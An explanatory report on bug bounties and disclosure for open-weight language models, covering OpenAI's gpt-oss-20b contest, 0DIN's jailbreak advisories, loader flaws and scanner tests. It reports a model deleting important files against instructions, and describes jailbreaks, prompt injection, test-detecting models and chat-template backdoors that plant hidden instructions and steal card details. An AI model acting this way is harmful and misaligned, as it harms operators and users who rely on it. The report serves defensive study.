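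Testing Granite with Guardian turned on is useful to operators who follow IBM's advice. It is less useful to someone who runs Granite alone, perhaps to save computing power, because the bounty does not reward attacks that only Guardian blocks. IBM says jailbreaks succeed only 0.03% of the time against Granite and Guardian together on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests. That figure does not cover attacks devised after HarmBench was written, which is a good reason to run a bounty.

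### The gpt-oss-20b contest

OpenAI announced its contest in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) on 5 August, the day it released the weights. Anyone with a suitable computer could test the same model that operators were running. Teams of up to five people had 21 days and could enter only once, according to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025).

The contest allowed each team up to five findings, according to rules that a participant copied from Sculley, Marks and Howard's *Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Teams could use any method that did not retrain the model or alter its weights. They had to supply prompts, outputs and a written account of how they found each problem. The topics included deception, sabotage, leaked data and models that behave differently when they detect a test. Findings stayed private until the deadline. The judges included people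 from OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

The judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth (the number of people it could affect), novelty, reproducibility and insight into method. They also scored the clarity of the whole entry and the quality of any code the team supplied. None of these scores depended directly on how often the model failed. A flaw affecting a very small group earned 1 for breadth, so the false accusation against one councillor would have scored poorly, however severe the harm.

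A finding that duplicated a known problem earned 0 for novelty. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, objected that it was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about and whether it had addressed them. The complaint is fair because an unfixed old flaw can harm an operator as much as a new one.

OpenAI's red-teaming challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). Ten teams won $50,000 each, so fewer than one entry in 50 earned money. The company Holistic AI (2025) won one of these prizes with University College London. Its team found attacks that worked only when gpt-oss-20b was acting as an agent that could use tools and pass tasks to other agents. One type of attack succeeded 67% of the time in the agent system and never against the model alone.

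Another entry led to a finding about OpenAI's closed models. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) traced a jailbreak to how models judge where text came from, and found the same weakness in o4-mini and three GPT-5 models. Tom's Hardware reported in *AI models handed over a cocaine recipe* (2026) that the work had won the contest. OpenAI can add protections to its hosted GPT-5 models, so a report about open weights may help users of those hosted models most.

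In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a contest entry about a flaw that could hurt an operator with no bad intentions. They asked the model to try its best to delete 90% of a set of files but not to delete the important ones. It deleted important files in all ten runs for two of the three arrangements of file names, and in one of ten runs for the third. The dangerous behaviour disappeared when they asked it to delete "most of the files" instead.

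OpenAI promised to publish a report after the contest, along with a set of tests based on validated findings. Neither appears to be public. The contest led to a workshop in October where 15 teams presented their work, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* by ndurner, a participant. Several teams also published papers.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI changed the weights of gpt-oss-20b in response to a finding from the contest. OpenAI's Hugging Face page still lists the model and doesn't mention a revised version. OpenAI has also released two safeguard models. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes them as fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models, but they have no clear link to the contest. OpenAI may have used the findings privately to train later models. For people running gpt-oss-20b, the known result is that the findings were published, and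 they have to find and apply the lessons themselves.

### How many trials a claim needs

The OLMo judges asked for 20 prompts, and Lin and colleagues ran some of their tests ten times. Whether these numbers are enough depends on what someone reporting a flaw is trying to prove.

Suppose a model card states that a model fails on 2% of a certain kind of request, and a tester suspects that the true figure is 5%. The tester picks requests of that kind at random, runs each one once and counts the failures. A model with a true failure rate of 2% will sometimes fail more often than that by chance, so the tester needs a threshold number of failures that such a model would reach in less than 5% of tests. The table gives this threshold for different numbers of requests, and the chance that a model with a true failure rate of 5% would reach it.

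| Trials | Failures expected at 2% | Failures expected at 5% | Threshold | Chance of catching a 5% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
| 50 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 24% |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 38% |
| 200 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 79% |
| 400 | 8 | 20 | 14 | 94% |

The tester learns very little from 20 trials. A model with a 2% failure rate has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once in those trials, and a model with a 5% rate has a slightly higher chance of never failing. The tester needs about 200 trials for a four-in-five chance of showing that the card is wrong. Comparing two versions of a model, such as an original and a derivative, takes about 460 trials on each version for the same chances of error, because the tester has to measure both rates.

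The report on invented laws needed only 20 prompts because OLMo failed so often. Even three failures in 20 would be strong evidence against a claimed failure rate of 2%. Small tests can show that a failure is common, but they measure its rate poorly. For example, Lin and colleagues ran one attack ten times and it worked eight times, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

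These calculations also hold only if the tester has not searched for a bad result. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time on every topic, and someone tests it on 20 topics, with 200 trials for each, and reports only the worst. The chance that at least one topic reaches the threshold of eight failures is 64%. At DEF CON the system recorded every prompt and output, which made it hard for participants to hide the model's successes, but nobody keeps such a record when a tester runs a downloaded copy at home. The developer can repeat the test with new prompts of the same kind, and a real flaw should show up again.

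Running one prompt 200 times measures how often the model fails on that prompt. To support a claim about legal questions in general, the tester has to try a range of them. The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as a failure, because a vague answer is neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance.

*Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by ndurner, a participant who received an honourable mention, describes results for gpt-oss-20b that varied greatly between hosting companies and between runs. Statistical tests led ndurner to reject findings that had looked significant. After the contest, ndurner corrected a chart in the entry because a wrong baseline had reversed the direction of one result. A flaw report should therefore include the raw outputs and the exact set-up, so that others can find such errors.

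### What to pay for when the weights are frozen

A bounty's rules influence what people find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Including examples of harm in the instructions led to more successful attacks, while defining the harm explicitly led to fewer. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both worked better than descriptions in between. Human testers may respond differently, but if nobody reports a flaw in a contest about something else, the model may still have it.

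One failing prompt can be worth a lot to a company that hosts its own model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offers $25,000 for a single prompt that gets the model to answer all five of the program's biological safety questions, and requires participants to keep the findings secret. A bounty for an open-weight model with the same secrecy rule would hide the flaw from the operators who have to act on it.

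A single prompt that exposes a flaw in a frozen model is usually worth a small payment as a lead for further investigation, with a limit on how many payments one person can claim. Ordinary jailbreaks are so easy to vary that a developer could otherwise spend its whole budget on versions of one weakness. A prompt that triggers a hidden backdoor is an exception, because it may be the only evidence that someone has tampered with the weights.

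A measured pattern deserves a larger reward, because it helps the developer correct the documentation and operators judge how serious the flaw is. Gray Swan, which runs contests in attacking AI systems, required attacks in one contest to succeed in all of several test cases. About 7% of submissions passed. This rule favours attacks that work widely, but it would reject a flaw that appears in 5% of conversations, which could still affect thousands of people. A bounty for flaws should therefore require a reliable estimate of the failure rate, but the rate need not be high.

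The largest payments should go to reusable tests. A good test includes the prompts, a rule for judging the answers, and a script that records the model version and settings and counts the failures. The developer can run it on the next model. An operator who has fine-tuned the model or changed its template can run it to check whether the flaw affects the copy in use. OpenAI's contest rewarded something similar, giving its top score for reproducibility only to automatic demonstrations that worked across variations of the problem.

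*Mind the Gap* (2025), the paper behind Holistic AI's winning entry, uses 38 harmful requests that gpt-oss-20b refused when asked directly, out of 50 drawn at random from HarmBench. Other people can reuse that list to see how far an attack weakens the model's refusals, but not to estimate how often the model refuses harmful requests in general, because the list excludes the 12 it did not refuse. A developer may also train its next model on the published prompts and get a good score without fixing the underlying weakness. The bounty's organisers can guard against this by keeping some prompts private.

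Paying for workarounds would also make sense. Operators of gpt-oss-20b, for example, can write "most of the files" instead of "90% of files" to lower the risk that Lin and colleagues found, without waiting for new weights. OpenAI gave each finding five scores, but none was for finding a workaround.

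## Bounty platforms independent of the developer

If a developer won't pay for a report about its model, a third party may buy it. In 2024 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, founded the 0Day Investigative Network, or 0DIN, to buy reports about language models and other generative AI.

The idea comes from software security. Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, the post that launched 0DIN, cites iDefense, which began paying for flaws in any vendor's products in 2002, and the Zero Day Initiative, which followed in 2005. Mozilla complained that AI companies' own bounties covered the supporting software but not the models, and that temporary contests helped only the company running them. An independent buyer also suits jailbreaks because the same jailbreak often works on models from many companies, and no single company has much reason to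 pay for the whole finding.

### From abstract to advisory

Under 0DIN's terms of 2 October 2026, a researcher can begin with an abstract, a short description of the flaw and a list of the affected models. Within three business days, 0DIN tells the researcher whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would pay, so researchers can avoid writing up in full a finding that 0DIN won't buy. If the researcher then sends the full details, 0DIN tries to confirm the flaw within two weeks.

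The two sides then agree on a contract, and 0DIN commits to paying within 30 days. Researchers can stay anonymous in the published advisory, but they must show 0DIN a government photo ID to be paid. If two people report the same flaw within seven days and its severity is at least medium, they split the bounty.

0DIN contacts the vendor only after it has a contract with the researcher. It looks for a security.txt file and, if the vendor has no formal security contact, tries generic addresses such as security@ and info@. The vendor gets an overview and can ask for the full report. The terms don't commit 0DIN to telling the vendor about a flaw if the researcher turns down the price.

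A researcher who signs the contract must keep the details confidential until publication, which is the last step. This is a serious drawback when the weights are open, because such a contract would have stopped the gpt-oss-120b users from posting their workaround on the hub page. Researchers are better off deciding whether to warn operators before they sign.

### What 0DIN pays for

0DIN's *Program Scope* listed these prices in June 2026:

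| Category | Price | Relevance to open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a model's weights or architecture | $15,000 | None, since the weights are public |
| Content manipulation: putting harmful or misleading material into what a model reads or writes | $5,000 | Applies |
| Interpreter jailbreak: escaping the sandbox in which a model runs code | $2,500 | Depends on the operator's set-up |
| Guardrail jailbreak: getting restricted content | $500–$1,000 | Applies |
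| Prompt extraction: revealing the system prompt | $100 | Not eligible for any listed model |

The prices are less settled than the table suggests. Under its October terms, 0DIN rates guardrail jailbreaks anywhere from low to high severity and pays up to $5,000 for high severity. In December 2026, its *AI Bug Bounty* page listed system-prompt extraction in the $2,500 tier, 25 times the June price.

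0DIN also buys flaws in AI applications if they start with a malicious prompt and end in an unauthorised action such as leaking data. It leaves most bugs in the surrounding software, like the one in Ollama, to other platforms such as huntr, which pays for flaws in model files and loaders.

0DIN probably wouldn't help the councillor whom a Llama model falsely accuses of fraud either, because it wants security vulnerabilities and that case involves no attacker. The same applies to a report of political slant. A report of a hidden backdoor has a better chance of being accepted, because in 2024 Mozilla listed poisoned training data among the weaknesses it wanted people to find.

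### Open models in scope

The June 2026 list included several open models: Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, IBM's Granite, Cohere's Command R, and BLOOM, which the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022. It did not include DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral or gpt-oss, although it had 12 entries for OpenAI. Qwen is so popular that a list without it is a poor guide to what people run. However, the list ended with an entry for "Other Models", and the October terms cover any commonly used model, whether commercial or open source.

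0DIN excludes certain jailbreaks for some of the named models. It does not pay for Granite jailbreaks that produce copyrighted text or instructions for making illegal drugs, or for Command R jailbreaks that produce the drug instructions. 0DIN usually tests a jailbreak on three subjects: copyright, drugs, and biological and chemical weapons. A Granite jailbreak therefore has to produce something about as serious as the last of these to earn money.

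0DIN's published advisories show that it accepts findings about models that are not on the list. It names most advisories after the attack, as in *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Patent Litigation Framing" Tactic*. Three other advisories about open models are *Forensic NIP Wrapper*, *Essay Title* and *End-of-Response Override*.

| Advisory | Open models affected include | Disclosed | Published | Days between |
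|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic NIP Wrapper | Command R, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Llama 4 Maverick | 13 March 2025 | 1 October 2025 | 202 |
| Essay Title | Command R, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Mistral 8B | 13 March 2025 | 17 October 2025 | 218 |
| End-of-Response Override | Command R, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout | 14 July 2025 | 12 February 2026 | 213 |
| Patent Litigation Framing | DeepSeek R1 and V3, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 | 15 July 2025 | 6 April 2026 | 265 |

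All four attacks also worked on closed OpenAI models, so it's unclear whether 0DIN would buy a flaw that exists only in Qwen. Someone who has found such a flaw can send 0DIN an abstract and find out within three days.

### The latest-generation rule

0DIN buys only flaws that affect the latest generation of a model. This makes sense for hosted models, because the developer eventually switches off the old version for everyone. But people can keep running old open-weight models for as long as they want.

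Suppose a researcher finds a phrase that makes Llama 3.3 ignore a school's instructions but doesn't work on Llama 4. The school would particularly want to hear about this flaw, because it could solve the problem by upgrading, but under the rule 0DIN wouldn't buy the report.

In practice, older models do appear in the advisories. The Patent Litigation Framing advisory includes Llama 3.3 but neither Llama 4 model, even though Llama 4 had been out for three months when the researchers disclosed the flaw. The attack also worked on newer models from other companies, such as Grok 4, which may be why the attack qualified. 0DIN also seems to keep testing after a disclosure, since the Forensic NIP Wrapper advisory includes Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released about three weeks after the disclosure date. 0DIN could also run each new attack on the older open models that people still download.

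The rule prevents people from collecting bounties by attacking old models with weak safety training. For open models, though, it would be better to limit bounties to models that many people still use, which recent downloads would measure well enough.

### When 0DIN publishes

0DIN publishes a flaw in an application within 30 days if it fails to reach the vendor in three attempts over two weeks. A vendor that answers gets up to 120 days to fix the flaw. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* sets similar limits of 15 business days and 120 days.

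0DIN has no deadline for publishing flaws in models. It publishes a flaw once it decides, "in our sole discretion", that mitigation has stopped the flaw from materially affecting mainstream models. For a hosted model, this can happen as soon as the company changes its service. That change doesn't fix downloaded copies, so 0DIN has to either keep the flaw secret indefinitely, which leaves operators unaware of it, or publish while copies are still vulnerable.

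The four advisories show that 0DIN does publish, after roughly seven to nine months. It doesn't give its reasons, but it may have decided that the open models were no longer mainstream or that the remaining risk was small. Nothing in the advisories indicates that anyone had fixed the open models before publication.

A deadline would suit open models better. 0DIN could follow the Zero Day Initiative, which publishes a limited advisory with a mitigation when a vendor misses the deadline. 0DIN would also have to keep to the deadline. It published *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection*, about a flaw in Mistral's hosted chat application, 190 days after disclosure. That is 70 days more than its current terms allow, though the terms may have been different at the time.

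### What the vendors did

0DIN tells customers that vendors use its reports to patch their systems. Its advisories list the affected models, the dates, the severity and usually the finder's name, but no response from the vendor. An operator of DeepSeek R1 can't learn from an advisory whether DeepSeek read the report, disputed it or trained a later model to resist the attack.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes on reports without paying for them, gives more information. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists seven vendors, with the date each was notified and any statement it made. DeepSeek replied within three weeks. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and said it would keep improving the model's protections. Meta and Mistral gave no statement. The center published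 50 days after it first notified vendors, much sooner than 0DIN did in any of the four cases above.

According to the center, various vendors altered their services to stop the jailbreaks. Those changes did not reach downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models.

### Who benefits

When an independent platform runs a bounty, someone other than the vendor pays to find flaws, and the vendor still gets the warning. An open-weight developer can use that warning to improve its next model, even if it never runs its own bounty.

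0DIN's *Public Disclosures* index lists 92 public reports and 832 hidden ones. 0DIN offers paying customers "hundreds of days of early access" to vulnerabilities, along with the full prompts and signatures for detecting each attack. A company that runs Llama 3.3 for its own clients could use these to block an attack months before 0DIN publishes it, which may be as close to a patch as the company can get. The public advisories usually describe the trick in general terms and leave out the signatures. An attacker may be able to work out the prompt from that description, but an operator who hasn't paid has to build a filter from scratch.

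*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005), an early economic analysis of this kind of business, reached a pessimistic conclusion. It modelled a middleman that pays finders for software flaws and sells the information to subscribers. In the model, users subscribe if the loss they expect to avoid is greater than the fee. If a subscription costs $10,000 and has a 50% chance of preventing an attack, only users who would lose more than $20,000 will buy it. Smaller users, such as the school with its homework helper, go without.

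Kannan and Telang found that an unregulated middleman almost always leaves society worse off than a free public coordinator like the CERT Coordination Center. The middleman can profit by protecting its subscribers and then leaking the flaw, because the danger to everyone else makes a subscription more attractive. A middleman that does not leak is better for society, but it beats the free coordinator only under certain conditions. A publicly funded coordinator that pays finders does better than the middleman in every case, because the payments bring in more reports and discourage attackers from searching.

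Unlike the leaking middleman, 0DIN promises to withhold model flaws until they no longer matter much. But Kannan and Telang's assumption that careful publication does no harm to non-subscribers is weaker for open weights. When there is no patch to install, operators who don't subscribe learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers.

0DIN also has a reason to publish late. Early access is worth more to customers the longer a flaw stays hidden, and 0DIN alone decides when to publish. There is no evidence that it delays for this reason, but a fixed deadline would remove the temptation.

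In spring 2026, Mozilla released 0DIN's scanner as free software, which it announced in *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*. The scanner came with 179 community probes, which are packaged attacks that anyone can run against a model, and six more from the bounty. Only the paid edition included the nearly 500 probes for flaws Mozilla had not yet disclosed.

Some reports also reach AVID, a public database of AI flaws. One entry (AVID, 2026) gives 0DIN's scores for how well a jailbreak worked on each model. Llama 3.3 scored 82, while DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o both scored 73. The scores help an operator choose between models, but the entry omits the number of trials, so small differences may not be meaningful.

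### Complaints about pay and secrecy

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the bounties that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run for their own models. OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six findings, and its average payout over three months was $250, the minimum. The writer thinks this is most likely because OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. But OpenAI might also be rejecting valid reports to save money, and outsiders can't check because it doesn't publish what it accepts or rejects. The writer wants companies to publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the reasons and the amounts paid.

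OpenAI describes its safety bounty as open to meaningful abuse and safety risks even when they are not security vulnerabilities, but that doesn't settle how it judges them. In November 2026, it raised the top payout in its bug bounty to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That sum is for exceptional critical findings, so it will make little difference to someone reporting an ordinary jailbreak.

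0DIN, which the post does not mention, does better on some of these points. It publishes prices by category and gives an estimate before the researcher hands over the details. It also publishes some of the findings it accepts, but not what it paid for them or which reports it rejected.

0DIN pays little for jailbreaks. It rated the flaws in all four advisories "low" severity, which under its current terms means up to $500, yet it put the same flaws at level 3, "Significant Risk", on its separate scale of harm to society. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new technique that works across many harmful questions, though only to approved researchers who agree to secrecy. A few hundred dollars is a reasonable price for one more variation on a known jailbreak, but it looks small for an attack that works on models from half a dozen companies, when 0DIN can sell the result to many customers.

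## Bounties for model files and the software that loads them

0DIN leaves most flaws in model files and loaders to other buyers. As with the Ollama bug, a loader's maintainer can fix such a flaw by releasing a version that reads dangerous files safely or refuses them. The update protects everyone who installs it, whichever models they run.

Operators also want this kind of fix, because a malicious file harms the person who loads it, perhaps by stealing passwords or taking over the computer. Even someone who runs a model with its refusals trained away has a good reason to update.

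### How loading a file can run code

Many machine-learning libraries have long saved models with pickle, a module that comes with Python. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that pickle stores an object as a small program for rebuilding it. Loading the file runs the program, so an attacker who can edit the file can add their own instructions. PyTorch, a popular library whose files contain pickles, now loads only the weights by default. If a user turns on pickle loading, PyTorch runs only functions from a fixed list.

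Files in Hugging Face's safetensors format contain no executable code, only the model's weights and one block of metadata, such as the model's settings. The remaining danger is that the software reading the metadata may treat a setting as a command.

### The NeMo case

Unit 42 found this mistake in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's uni2TS, and FlexTok, which researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL created. All three passed a model's metadata to Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains, to build the parts of the model that the metadata named. But Hydra would also run almost any other Python function named there, including functions that execute commands on the computer. An attacker could edit the metadata of a popular model and upload it as an improved version. FlexTok and uni2TS used only safetensors files, but this safer format did not protect their users.

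Palo Alto Networks notified the developers in April 2025. The FlexTok researchers changed their code in June, and Salesforce deployed a fix on 31 July and issued CVE-2026-22584. NVIDIA issued CVE-2025-23304 and released its fix in NeMo 2.3.2. Salesforce and NVIDIA both rated the flaw high severity.

NeMo now checks every name in the metadata against a list of permitted packages. It then imports whatever the name refers to and checks that too, because an attacker can reach a dangerous function indirectly through a permitted package. Hydra's developers chose a weaker fix, a list of forbidden names, which Unit 42 calls trivially easy to evade. As of January 2026, they had not yet included it in a released version.

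More than 700 models on Hugging Face were in NeMo's format that month, and none of them had to change. The flaw had probably existed since 2020, but by December 2025 Unit 42 had found no malicious file that used it. Operators who stay on an old version of NeMo, perhaps because their application depends on it, are still exposed. Other libraries may have the same flaw. Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way.

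### Hidden instructions in a chat template

A chat template is also a small program, and it runs every time someone sends the model a message. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template is in the same file as the weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered templates without touching the weights. Their templates checked the user's message for a chosen phrase and, if it appeared, inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise the model received the same text as it would have with the original template.

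The researchers tested 18 models on 500 factual questions in each condition, with a hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase appeared, and changed by less than two percentage points when it didn't. The effect varied a lot between models. Llama 3.1 70B got almost every question wrong, while Qwen3-4B still answered 68% correctly. In a separate test, a shopping agent sent fake card details to the researchers' server in all four trials, then completed the purchase as normal.

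Updating the loader won't easily fix this, because a loader is supposed to run the template. The operator can fix it by restoring the developer's official template, which requires no retraining. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a model file's template with the official one. It also flags harmless differences, such as a company's own safety instructions or a correction to a faulty template, so someone still has to read the results.

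Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face decided that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system, but said it would consider the issue in future designs. LM Studio, which makes an application for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Few users could do that, because the malicious addition was under ten lines long, in templates that can run to hundreds of lines, inside a file that a text editor can't display properly.

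There is little evidence that attackers are using poisoned templates. Hodgkinson, in *Trust at Inference Time*, examined the templates of about 157,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found no malicious ones. *Canary*, an unsigned audit of 185,000 models, reports 24 dangerous templates, or about one in 7,700. Twenty try to run code through an unpatched loader, and four secretly steer the model's answers. At least one of the four is in a model with "test" in its name, so it may be an experiment.

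The two audits may disagree because Hodgkinson removed duplicates and reviewed only about 50 templates. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on the site in April 2026, so Hodgkinson may have counted some different templates as duplicates.

### What hub scanners catch

Hugging Face scans every upload for known malware and unsafe pickle files, and runs tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. None of these checks looks for hidden instructions in a template. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models, and the completed scan of one of them showed no warning. They then removed the models.

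The scanners do better with pickles. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compares several tools on 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones:

| Scanner | Malicious files caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 5 | 16 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 37 | 0 |

One of the 84 files had the wrong label and contained no malicious payload, so each tool really missed one fewer.

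*DITTO* (2026), a paper on another scanner, explains that ModelScan mainly looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, while a third tool, Fickling, permits only functions on a list of safe ones. PickleScan combines the two methods. A list of dangerous functions fails when an attacker finds one that isn't on it, and Hydra's repair has the same weakness. PickleScan missed some files for this reason, and others because the attacker had hidden one pickle inside another. All 16 of ModelScan's false alarms came from a function that harmless models use routinely.

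ModelShield, the new tool in the comparison, monitors what a file does as it loads, so it doesn't matter how the attacker disguised the code. But it can't catch a file that does nothing malicious during the test, and many of its misses are files of this kind.

A 6% false-alarm rate is a bigger problem on a hub than in a test because nearly all the files on a hub are harmless. Suppose 10 models in 10,000 are malicious. PickleScan, at its measured rates, would catch about nine of them and flag about 630 harmless models, so only about one warning in 70 would be correct. The false-alarm rate on Hugging Face could differ if the test files don't closely resemble what people upload. Users who see many false warnings will probably start to ignore them.

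Files in less common formats can get past the scanners. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes tests of Hugging Face's scanners with newly made malicious files. Two malicious files in the Skops format were labelled "Safe", although none of the scanners could read that format. "Not scanned" would have been accurate and would have given users a reason to be careful. Hugging Face displays the most severe verdict from any of its scanners, so one scanner can catch a file that another misses, but this also led it to label harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they contained a type of layer that can hold custom code.

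### Huntr's move to contests

For several years, Huntr was the main place to get paid for reporting flaws in open-source AI software. It originally covered any open-source project, then narrowed to AI in November 2023. Palo Alto Networks bought it in July 2025. In June 2026, Huntr was still offering up to $1,500 for flaws in AI software and up to $3,000 for flaws in model files.

Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026 and locked the remaining reports on 31 July. It kept unprocessed reports private and paid nothing for them. Finders and maintainers had until 30 August to download their records. Huntr advised maintainers to move to another system, such as GitHub Security Advisories, which lets a project discuss a flaw privately and then publish a notice.

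Huntr now runs contests in place of the old programme. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* describes target agents such as a stock-brokerage assistant or a medical triage bot, which Huntr runs in a closed environment. Contestants try to make the agent do something forbidden, software checks whether they succeeded, and prizes depend on the final ranking.

Huntr made the change mainly to reduce the burden on maintainers, who had to judge every report. That burden had become heavy for Ollama. In spring 2026, 42 of the first 62 reports on Huntr's *ollama / ollama* page were duplicates, 14 were pending and six had been withdrawn by their finders. Many described ways to crash Ollama with a malformed model file. Huntr offered $750 for a high-severity flaw and $1,500 for a critical one, enough to attract people who can search the code with an AI tool in an afternoon.

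Maintainers had complained about such incentives before the change. For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2025), Ayala, Ngo and Garcia surveyed and interviewed maintainers, most of whom had used Huntr. The maintainers' biggest difficulties were finders who cared mainly about money or CVE identifiers, and pressure to review reports. They most valued private disclosure of flaws and the visibility the bounty gave their project.

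The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, stopped accepting reports through Huntr. According to its *huntr.com discontinued*, "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Finders can still report flaws through Apache's own channels, but they won't be paid.

The contests spare maintainers this work, but they don't replace the old bounty. Palo Alto Networks may learn something about AI agents from an attack on a brokerage bot built by Huntr, but that attack won't uncover another memory leak in Ollama.

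Huntr still pays for reports of flaws in model formats, though it plans to turn this programme into contests too. It caps payments for pickle flaws at $1,500, according to its *Submit a Model Format vulnerability* page. The programme also covers backdoors hidden in the model itself, so someone with evidence of one could be paid for reporting it. Huntr aims to review reports within 45 days, but it doesn't promise a CVE identifier or a publication date.

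The terms could also delay a fix. Under Huntr's *Participation Terms*, finders assign their rights in a report to Palo Alto Networks and agree not to disclose it to any third party. Read literally, this stops a finder from warning the loader's maintainer, although Huntr may choose to pass the report on. Palo Alto Networks sells a product that detects malicious models, so a flaw is useful to the company even while the loader remains unpatched. There is no evidence that it withholds reports from maintainers, but before submitting anything, a finder should get written permission to contact them.

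### Google's pause

Google has run a bounty program for its own open-source software since 2022. In 2025, it listed memory errors in file-reading code among the flaws it wanted reported, and paid between $101 and $7,500 for flaws in its products.

AI-written reports overwhelmed this programme as well. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported in March that many submissions contained made-up ways to trigger a bug or described bugs that hardly mattered. Google began to demand stronger proof, but on 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid".

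Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, describes Google's open-source bounty as suspended until 2027, but Google has promised only an update in the first quarter of that year and has not said when the bounty will fully resume. Google still accepts reports about supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with the code or the way Google distributes it. Flaws in open-source projects closely tied to Google's AI products go to a separate AI bounty.

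Google also points researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Paying for repairs makes sense when possible bugs have become easy to find. A maintainer can run a proposed patch against the project's tests, although reviewing a bad patch still takes time.

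The Internet Bug Bounty also paused new submissions because of AI-generated reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

### Where to report a loader flaw now

Huntr has closed its bounty programme for software, so anyone who finds a flaw in a software project has to report it to the project itself. Hugging Face, which maintains Transformers, a widely used library for running models, takes security reports at security@huggingface.co.

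The loaders llama.cpp, vLLM and Ollama have their code on GitHub. Reporters can look for each project's current reporting policy under the Security tab on its page, which also has a private report form if the maintainers have turned it on. If a project doesn't answer, the CERT Coordination Center can try to reach its maintainers.

Huntr might pay for a flaw that a malformed GGUF file triggers in Ollama. All model formats are in scope, but Huntr says the programme is for model files and not source code, so researchers may want to ask before submitting a report.

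When the fault is in a component that several loaders share, the finder should tell that component's maintainer as well as the projects that use it. In its rules, Google asked finders to report such flaws to the component's owner first, and to wait until 30 days after the fix before telling Google. That order can leave users exposed if the owner is slow. In the NeMo case, NVIDIA and Salesforce protected their users without waiting for Hydra.

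Maintainers who receive dozens of automated reports will look first for signs that a flaw is real. A finder can help by testing the newest version, searching for earlier reports of the same bug, and supplying a harmless file that triggers it. Ayala and colleagues found that the lack of a working demonstration was one of maintainers' three biggest difficulties.

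## Publishing a flaw that will stay in circulation

When a flaw is in the software that loads a model, the maintainers can prepare a fix before anyone announces the flaw. Many copies of released weights will never be updated, so someone who finds a flaw in the weights has to decide when to publish without waiting for every copy to be fixed.

### The case for an embargo

Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately and publish after a delay. This delay, called an embargo, is often 90 days. Cattell and colleagues give the example of researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT repeat its training data, told OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) contrasts coordinated disclosure with full disclosure, in which the finder tells everyone at once and attackers may learn of the flaw before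 users have a defence.

An embargo protects users if attackers don't already know of the flaw, the vendor produces a fix in time, and users get it. The developer of an open-weight model may well produce a fix, but many users will never get it.

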